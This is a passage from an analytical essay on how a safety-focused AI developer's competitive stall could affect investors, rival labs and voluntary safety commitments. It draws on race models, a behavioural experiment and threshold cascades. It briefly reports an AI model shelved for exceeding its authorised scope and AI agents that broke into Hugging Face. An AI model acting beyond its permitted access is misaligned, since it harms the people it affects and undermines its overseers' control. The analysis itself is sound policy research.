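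The shares rose on each of the next four days, and the week's gain reached 37%, according to AktienCheck's review of the week, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). This makes it less likely that index funds had pushed the price up only temporarily, because some of the gain should then have disappeared once they stopped buying. But each later rise may have had its own cause. Some traders may also have been buying ahead of Anthropic's expected entry into the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. JPMorgan estimated that index funds would then have to buy about $12.7 billion of the shares.

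The rise on 4 December is easier to interpret. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by around 8% that day, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), while Anthropic gained 4.1%. If we use these chipmakers as the market benchmark and assume that Anthropic's $\beta$ is 1, its abnormal return was about 12%. Chipmakers are a crude benchmark, but the difference at least suggests good news specific to Anthropic, and the main news was that a rival had fallen behind.

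### Investors' doubts in September and October

A company can start a postponed training run whenever it chooses, but it can't simply decide to catch up once its models have fallen behind. When Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had plenty of money and, in Mowshowitz's view, had recently had the best model available. Investors could take the delay as a sign of confidence. The same announcement from a company that had lost its lead might sound like an excuse, so the trading on 30 November is weak evidence of how investors would treat a careful developer that was losing.

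Anthropic came closer to that position in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Wang, Hu and Vinn (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Reuters, 18 September) that some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic was still the leading supplier of AI to businesses. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

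Other investors were not worried. They thought Anthropic had a large lead among businesses, that big companies are slow to change suppliers, and that the leading developers would keep overtaking one another anyway. Some considered cheap open-weight models, which companies can run on their own computers, a bigger threat than OpenAI.

Three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum, less than a week after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. One person said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Wang and colleagues did not report that Anthropic had shortened any safety work, and nobody could have trained a new model in the nineteen days since Astra came out, so investors' doubts could at most have affected when Anthropic released a model it already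 had. Still, the company was discussing its release schedule with a competitor and an approaching share sale in mind while its revenue was growing by almost half in a quarter, and the pressure would be greater in a real stall.

Investors also seem to have cared more about the pace of releases than about governance. The investment managers who called Todd Underwood, the former Anthropic engineering leader, asked him little about governance. But people close to the offering expected prospective investors to ask how slower releases would affect Anthropic's finances and valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Inc. Russia. Anthropic's advisers and existing investors said the effect should be small because its current models already earned so much. That is plausible for a short delay, though the advisers and investors stood to gain from a high price.

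Anthropic presented its third-quarter figures to investors on 14 October, and the slowdown in growth disappointed some of them. CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* reports that some attendees discussed a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, down from the roughly $2 trillion they had expected. The figures probably explain only part of this 25% fall. Prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by only about 4% on the news, as Mowshowitz noted, because traders already knew that the company had been through a difficult period. AI shares were also falling at the time, as investors grew nervous about how much borrowed money was paying for data centres.

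The investors in CNA's report blamed slower growth and the cost of AI, not caution. Gavin Baker, the investor who had noticed faster growth in October, found the figures encouraging. According to Asianet Newsable, he pointed out that Anthropic was generating cash and that 75% of its spending on computing power went to training. Serving existing customers therefore took relatively little of that spending. Anthropic's one slowdown did not lead investors to conclude publicly that caution is uncompetitive, but it was too mild to show what they would conclude from a lasting loss of position.

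### OpenAI's funding after its pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again, more broadly, in late September, and it shelved a model planned for October. In September, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early funding talks at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. By the end of that month, after the broader pause had become public, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These were only the terms it hoped to get, but OpenAI evidently did not expect the pauses to ruin its prospects.

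OpenAI then had to lower its demands. By 23 October, its target valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026, *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage*). In November it cut the amount it was seeking to $20 billion. It had secured $11 billion of that, and some large investors had shown little enthusiasm, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*. The lower valuation is still 47% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money in March.

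The reported objections concern money. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* mentions a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion, the price, and doubts about the company's spending commitments and revenue figures, but not the pauses. Technology shares were also falling throughout these weeks, so OpenAI might have had to accept less even with a perfect record.

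OpenAI's pauses may have cost it more than these accounts suggest. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that revenue growth had stalled since the end of September, largely because of a sluggish debut for GPT-6.2. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's target. But GPT-6.2 was not yet out when Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, which appeared on 26 October, so its weak debut can't explain the stalled growth in October. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but shelved it because it did not stay within its authorised scope.

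Nobody knows how well the shelved model would have sold, and a model that exceeds its instructions might have driven customers away. Still, the reports could have cited caution but instead cited a disappointing product, much as they did when Meta's Llama 4 failed. If Anthropic had shelved a model on safety grounds and then missed its revenue target, many people would probably have connected the two.

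### How investors can make a loss worse

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) how a temporary loss can grow because investors react to it. Their model is about fund managers who buy assets that other traders have priced too low. The managers use clients' money, and the clients don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it directly. When the fund loses money, they can't tell whether the manager had bad luck or bad judgement, so they withdraw some of what is left. If the manager has invested the whole fund, the rule is

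$$F_2 = F_1(1 - aL)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the funds under management before and after the loss, $L$ is the fraction lost, and $a$ is the clients' sensitivity to performance. At a sensitivity of 1, clients withdraw nothing and the fund shrinks only by what it lost. At a sensitivity of 2, a 10% loss cuts the fund by 20%, half of it through the loss and half through withdrawals.

The withdrawals also affect the price. Suppose an asset is worth $100 million, but pessimistic traders would hold its price down to $70 million without the fund. The fund invests all of its $20 million, which raises the price to $90 million. Then the traders' pessimism grows by $5 million, which would lower the price to $85 million if the fund still had $20 million to invest. But its clients see a loss and withdraw money, so the manager has to sell, which lowers the price further. At a sensitivity of 2, the price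 settles at $81 million, a loss of 10%, and the fund has $16 million left. The clients have withdrawn money just as the return from buying the asset and waiting has risen from 11% to 23%.

An investor in an AI developer has much the same problem as the clients. When a model is late or a quarter is weak, she may not know whether the cause was late chips or a lasting policy of caution.

The analogy is weaker for withdrawals. Someone who sells Anthropic shares sells them to another investor, and Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised. The harm comes when it next tries to raise capital, or when employees paid partly in shares decide to leave, which takes longer than a run on a fund. Some large investors also know more than the clients in the model. The Tech Portal reports that the buyers of Anthropic's $26 billion private placement included Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which make AI chips,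 and Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic computing power. These companies would lose a big customer if Anthropic failed, so they might keep supporting it. But Alphabet and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic and might welcome a weaker rival.

An AI developer is more vulnerable than the fund in another respect. The asset in the model is worth $100 million however far its price falls, and everyone eventually learns this. A developer that can't pay for research will make worse AI models, so investors' loss of confidence can reduce what the company is really worth.

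### Anthropic's computing bills

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Around half of the total is for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. In early November, prospective investors were already citing its spending commitments as a reason to demand a lower price, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026).

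Anthropic has roughly $250 billion available, enough to cover more than three years of bills at the first year's rate, even without any revenue. But the bills will probably grow. If the remaining $826 billion fell due evenly over the following nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year.

A shortage of money does more damage when much of a company's spending is fixed. Suppose that in a few years Anthropic plans to spend $120 billion in a year, of which $90 billion goes to contracts it can't cancel. It expects $70 billion from customers and $50 billion from investors. A data centre opens late and revenue is 10% below plan, leaving the company $7 billion short. If investors respond as the clients do at a sensitivity of 2, they provide 20% less, or $40 billion, and the gap grows to $17 billion. All of it has to come out of the $30 billion that isn't under contract, a cut of 57%.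 Without the investors' reaction, the cut would have been 23%. That $30 billion pays for staff, extra computing power at short notice and any safety work that customers don't demand. The company would still have the computing power it had contracted for, and could use any that its customers no longer needed to do research, provided it kept enough researchers.

The cuts could then lower revenue again. To isolate what investors add, let $k$ be the further shortfall in revenue, in percentage points, for each 1% cut in their funding. If investors keep responding in the same way, the shortfalls add up to

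$$\text{total shortfall} = \frac{L}{1 - ak}$$

as long as $ak$ is below 1. With $k = 0.25$ and a sensitivity of 2, the late data centre's 10% becomes 20%. With a sensitivity of 1, it becomes only about 13%. Investors would probably react more strongly to a lasting handicap than to a late building, so their sensitivity should be higher if they blame caution. If that raised it from 1 to 2, the mistake alone would add almost 7 percentage points to a stall that caution did not cause. The company would then be further behind its rivals, and the investors who blamed caution would feel that events had proved them right. If $ak$ reached 1 or more, the shortfalls would keep growing until the company found money elsewhere, renegotiated its contracts or failed.

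These numbers are invented. For now, Anthropic's $k$ is probably close to zero, because it can pay for its research for some time without raising more money from investors. It could also borrow. Mowshowitz rates its bonds BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders already see some risk. They would charge more interest after a stall, and each extra percentage point on $100 billion of debt would cost $1 billion a year.

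OpenAI has less protection because it is losing billions of dollars a month and had not completed its funding round by early December. TechCentral.ie reports that some analysts think it may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion. If investors also provide less money than it planned for, OpenAI will have less to spend on catching up, whether its revenue stalled because GPT-6.2 disappointed customers or because OpenAI had shelved the preceding model.

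## What rival developers would learn and do

A careful company's stall would affect its rivals in two ways. The first is an *information effect*: rivals may conclude that caution is a bigger competitive disadvantage than they had thought, and take less care. The second is a *competition effect*: with one fewer strong rival, they lose less ground by waiting and may be able to take more care. Most models of AI races include only the competition effect, because they assume that developers already know how much safety work would set them back.

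### A race between teams

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's succeeds, and 0 after a disaster. The number $e$ measures enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

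Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team reduces its safety until a better chance of winning is no longer worth the added danger, which happens at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 75% with four and 80% with five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win. Its own carelessness then matters less often, but it gains as much as before from cutting a corner.

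AI developers publish benchmark scores, so their situation is closer to a second version of the model, in which every team knows all the capabilities. In that version, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$. If $e$ is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1. The runner-up could then overtake it only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could win while keeping some precautions.

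This version is more dangerous on average, with a risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. But according to Jensen and colleagues, Emery-Xu and others (2022) later found that making capabilities public lowers the risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

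The second version also shows why it matters which team stalls and how badly. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and $e$ is 1.

| What happens | Winner's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stalls | 0.1 | 90% |
| The runner-up falls to last place | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader falls to last place | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader slips to 0.75 | 0.05 | 95% |

If the leader loses only a little ground, the race becomes closer and more dangerous, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much caution hurts competitiveness. This may be the most relevant case for Anthropic, since the leading developers are close together. The competition effect makes developers more careful only if the stall leaves one of them with a comfortable lead.

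### Losing a careful rival

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much difference one competitor could make. It models the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. With three labs racing, each spends 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With two, each spends 11% and the chance falls to 53%. When there are fewer labs, each bears more of the danger its own speed adds and has fewer rivals to take the commercial prize from.

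In that comparison, however, the lab that leaves was racing as hard as the others. Gan separately calculates how two labs respond when a third holds back. Together, the two sets of results give a rough idea of what would change if a careful lab dropped out.

| Third lab's spending on capability | Spending by each of the other two | Risk with three labs | Fall in risk if the third drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
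| 50% | 50% | 75% | 22 points |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 15 points |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 12 points |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 4 points |

The more careful the third lab was, the less its departure reduces the risk, because a very careful lab adds little danger and its restraint has already slowed the others somewhat.

These figures are illustrative and assume that, at a given pace, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs. The differences are much smaller if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. Restraint also doesn't always slow rivals. With three equal labs, a small amount of restraint by one makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times the rest of a lab's stake.

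Even if Anthropic stalled, it would remain a well-supplied competitor for years, because it can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. Its rivals might also doubt that it had stalled, since it could be holding back better models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms are less able to sustain a slow pace when they can hide their latest capabilities, because either one could build up a lead before the other responds. A rival that suspected Anthropic of hiding a lead would have little reason to slow down.

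### Where the money and chips go

A stalled developer may lose customers and staff to its rivals, which would then have more resources. Whether this makes them more careful depends partly on how many rivals there are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In their model, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of firms grows.

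Their model has a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI, and giving each more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe because they spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above it, more resources raise the risk. Firms in such a crowded race expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they keep going because a catastrophe would hurt them whoever caused it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A stall could have a similar effect without any policy, but only if it left few enough firms in the race.

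Computing power might also become cheaper if a stalled developer bought less of it. Jensen and colleagues find that lower prices make a race between identical developers safer only if the tradeoff between safety and performance is weak. If a developer multiplies its computing power for both purposes by $k$, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

$$k^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

where $\theta$ again measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, so that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5. If $\theta$ is 0.5, four times the computing power improves the odds by 41%. If $\theta$ is 1.5, it worsens them by 29%. The turning point is at $\theta = \alpha/\beta$, which is 1 in this example.

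Who gets the resources also matters. In the same model, a developer with a large enough cost advantage can win without neglecting safety, but a small advantage can make the race more dangerous. Helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes the race safer, while helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes it more dangerous. If the reverse also holds, a loss of resources at Anthropic would not necessarily make the race less safe, because its safety grade from the Future of Life Institute was only slightly better than OpenAI's. This comparison is loose, though, because the model defines a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, while the institute's reviewers graded policies and practices.

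### An experiment on falling behind

The stalled company would also have to decide how careful to be from then on. Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which a leader may pause until safety research catches up, but a firm that is behind always develops as fast as it can. A careful leader that fell behind would then have a reason to give up its caution, and its rivals might respond.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The table gives a player's earnings per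 round in the experiment's currency, of which 100 units were worth £2.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could still lose everything earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the fraction of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

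The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round onward, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing the early results. This group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

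The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest statistical model, players who had last chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a model that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio was 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that people who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. The fullest model estimates that each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would take a player from 50% when level to 57% when one step behind. But this applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the model leaves out players' first choices (p = 0.113). For players whose last choice had been Unsafe,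 the estimates suggest that being behind made Unsafe less likely. The paper's title overstates this evidence. The researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

The rules may explain part of the pattern. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real developer in third place can still cause a serious accident. The prize also made a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player whose rival always chose Safe would earn 59 units by also choosing Safe every time. Choosing Unsafe once would win the player the whole prize and raise expected earnings to 103 units.

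An experiment like this can show whether people respond to a particular incentive in a simple setting, and these participants did seem to respond to what their rivals did. But it can't show how strongly a company would respond, because nobody in the experiment had a board, a regulator or a safety team, and the most anyone could earn on top of a fixed £2 was £5. It also provides no evidence about the information effect, because every participant knew exactly what the consequences of each choice would be.

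### What rivals don't already know

Rival developers don't know exactly how much their own safety measures hold them back, but they know much more about it than outsiders do. OpenAI can measure how much computing power its safeguards use and how long reviews delay its models. A stall at Anthropic would add only weak evidence to that.

Suppose a rival estimates from its own records that safety work slows it by 5%, with a standard error of 2 points. It takes a competitor's stall as a sign that the true figure is 20%, but with a standard error of 15 points. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error:

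$$\frac{5/2^2 + 20/15^2}{1/2^2 + 1/15^2} \approx 5.3$$

The stall raises the rival's estimate from 5% to 5.3%. An investor who also started at 5%, but with an error of 10 points, would move to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the exact figures, people with good records of their own should learn less from someone else's failure.

Rivals know less about precautions they haven't tried. A company that has never held back a finished model for four months doesn't know how many customers it would lose by doing so, so it is in much the same position as the investor. The information effect should therefore be strongest for long delays and broad restrictions on use, and weakest for classifiers and routine testing.

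A safety lab's failure may not teach its rivals to move faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that developers have more reason to race when safety research progresses slowly, and more reason to hold back when the risk of disaster is higher. If a careful company stalled because its safety research was going badly, its rivals might decide that waiting was pointless. If it stalled because it had found something dangerous in its newest model and refused to release it, they would have reason to check their own models. Jensen and colleagues treat the belief that safety is hard to achieve as a reason to spend more on it, so a rival that concluded from the failure that safety is hard might become more careful.

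### News or argument

A stall could change a rival's decisions even if it taught the rival nothing. People within a company disagree about how careful to be. Today, an employee at Google or OpenAI who wants a longer safety review can point out that Anthropic takes similar precautions and has grown quickly. After a stall, a colleague who wants to release the model sooner could cite Anthropic as a warning. Neither would need a new estimate of how much the review slows the company down. Google's response to ChatGPT seems to have worked partly like this, since Google could learn little from a competitor's success about how much time its own reviews were taking.

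I would expect this to matter more than the news itself, at least for precautions that rivals already use.

A rival's internal records could test whether it learned from the stall or mainly used it as an argument. If the company had learned something, it would revise its written estimates of what safety costs before changing its policy. If it mainly used the stall as an argument, it would change the policy without revising the estimates, and the people citing the stall would often be those who had wanted the change for months.

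Which precautions a company cut would also help show whether it was learning from the failure or using it as an excuse. A company that was learning would reconsider the precautions it knew least about, such as long delays, and would have little reason to change those whose costs it had measured. It should also reconsider its cuts if investigators later found that a chip shortage, rather than caution, had stalled the other company, whereas a company that wanted an excuse would probably keep the looser policy. An evaluator with the kind of access METR has at Anthropic might be able to check this, but outsiders would usually see only the final policy.

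To separate both explanations from the competition effect, an analyst could look at stalls by companies that don't sell themselves on safety. When Llama 4 disappointed, Meta's rivals faced a weaker competitor but learned almost nothing about how much caution holds a company back. If developers loosen their precautions only after a careful company stalls, competition alone can't explain it. An analyst who compares only dates could still get this wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Google was behind at the time, so the analyst might conclude that weaker competition had made OpenAI more careful.

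## How voluntary commitments depend on rivals

A developer keeps most of its beliefs about its rivals private, but some appear in its published safety policy. A *voluntary commitment* is a safety promise that the law does not require and that the developer can withdraw. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published such promises about their most capable models, and all three have allowed for the possibility that competitors will be less careful.

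### The competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* lets a company relax a safeguard if its rivals go ahead without one. OpenAI included one when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may have changed since.

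In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company used them.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes three situations in which the company promises to be careful, rather than those in which it may relax.

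| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own "highly capable" one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it does |
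| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to increase it further.

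Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has such a model and is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic is unsure which situation it is in, because both require clear or strong evidence. This uncertainty could be common, since developers keep their newest models secret and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information it needs. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would be free not to. Its current training delay seems to be one of these cases, since Amodei presents it as a voluntary step.

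If Anthropic fell behind, it could become less cautious without changing its policy. It would no longer have a significant lead, so it would not have to delay if even one competitor at the frontier had failed to contain the risk.

Anthropic might justify going ahead by arguing that its model adds little to the danger rivals already create. The policy makes this harder to do quietly. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report that contains it. Changes to the policy itself, however, need only the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust.

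### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's main promise was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse and publishing regular risk reports. The second contains more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

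Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were ready. The second reason was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company could hardly meet the toughest requirements alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

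Anthropic argued in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

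Rivals' behaviour explains less of the change than Kaplan's remark suggests. Careful rivals would have solved the competitive part of the problem, but an ambiguous test would still be ambiguous, and a security standard that nobody can meet would still be out of reach even if every developer tried to meet it.

Anthropic was also responding to a situation that it feared but acknowledged had "not yet arisen". It reported that it had put the safeguards for its current models in place alone and "at reasonable costs", but it gave up the promise because of what it thought future precautions would cost. Its revenue grew by 132% that quarter. A safety-branded developer may therefore weaken its commitments even while growing very fast, if it expects to lose by keeping them.

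Critics objected that Anthropic had changed the nature of its promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the company could have made its commitment conditional on other developers from the start, and that switching from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a "massive" change. The old promise was not quite absolute, since a footnote in version 2 let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. But Anthropic itself now describes the old policy as one that applied regardless of what other developers did, so the critics' reading is understandable.

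Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing the wording was more honest, and a modest promise may be more useful than an ambitious one if the company is more likely to keep it. But a conditional promise gives other developers less to rely on. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023. By the time Anthropic made its pause conditional in 2026, both had already added provisions about rivals to their policies.

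### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with the kind of access METR now has at Anthropic. Anthropic committed to this "voluntarily and unilaterally" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, as Mowshowitz noted from its prospectus, though it delayed its next training run without waiting for anyone else.

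On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals on 30 November, hours after Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether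 developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by their *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict what comes next in a text. The standards would have to be shared so that more careful companies were not at "a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

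| Promise | Does it bind the company whatever rivals do? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Yes | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes | It covers one model |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Yes | It is a trial |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Unclear, since Altman offered them to match Anthropic's | OpenAI can end the arrangement |
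| White House accord | Not legally | Nobody can enforce it |
| OpenAI's capability limits | No, they require shared standards | The details are missing |
| OpenAI's pledge never to build superintelligence that takes control from humanity | Yes, as worded | OpenAI decides when it applies |

Amodei made a promise much like OpenAI's last one, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Neither leader made his pledge conditional on rivals. But the pledges don't restrict what either company is doing now, and each company would judge for itself whether its pledge applied. Apart from the training delay, the promises that hold regardless of what rivals do either require little of the company or are hard to test. The promises that require the most, because they would slow development for years, depend on what everyone else does.

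### A threshold example

If companies keep their promises only while enough others do, one withdrawal can lead to more. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example was a riot that people join once enough others have.

Suppose five companies have each promised to hold back any model that fails a safety test. Company A plans to keep the promise whatever the others do. B will keep it if at least one other company does, C needs two others, D needs three and E needs all four. While all five are committed, every condition is met. Then A changes its mind and withdraws. E now has three committed rivals but needs four, so it withdraws too. That leaves D with two when it needs three, then C with one when it needs two, and then B with none, so all three withdraw in turn even though only A changed its mind.

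Now suppose the five companies need 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 committed rivals to keep their own commitments. If A withdraws, each of the remaining four still has three committed rivals, which is more than any of them needs, so they all stay committed.

The second group survives partly because its companies are less demanding on average, but how requirements are distributed also matters. Five companies that each needed two others would be as demanding on average as the first group, yet any one of them could leave without causing the rest to follow. The first group is fragile because one company starts with only as many others as it needs, and each withdrawal leaves another company one short.

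The effect of a withdrawal also depends on which company leaves. If E had been the first to leave the first group, the other four would have stayed. The most damaging company to lose is the one whose promise depends least on the others. On embedded evaluators, Anthropic resembles A, since it committed alone and OpenAI followed. On delaying a highly capable model when it has no lead, Anthropic resembles E, because it would delay only if every relevant competitor were careful. Others might follow if Anthropic withdrew its commitment on evaluators, but withdrawing its conditional promise to delay would probably influence them much less.

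### A safety lab that stalls

Suppose a safety lab has promised to be cautious, and its progress stalls. It can then withdraw the promise or keep it. Even if it keeps it, its rivals may decide that caution is more of a handicap than they had thought, and want more labs to commit to it before they do.

| A's decision | Extra committed rivals each other company now needs | Result if they first needed 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Result if they first needed 1, 1, 1 and 2 |
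|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws | None | Nobody stays | The other four stay |
| Keeps its promise | One | Only A stays | All five stay |
| Keeps its promise | Two | Only A stays | All five stay |
| Withdraws | Two | Nobody stays | Nobody stays |

In the fragile group, A can't save the others' commitments by keeping its own, because a small change in their beliefs is enough to make them withdraw. In the sturdier group, it sometimes can. If the others each need two more committed rivals than before, all five commitments survive when A keeps its own, and none survive when it withdraws.

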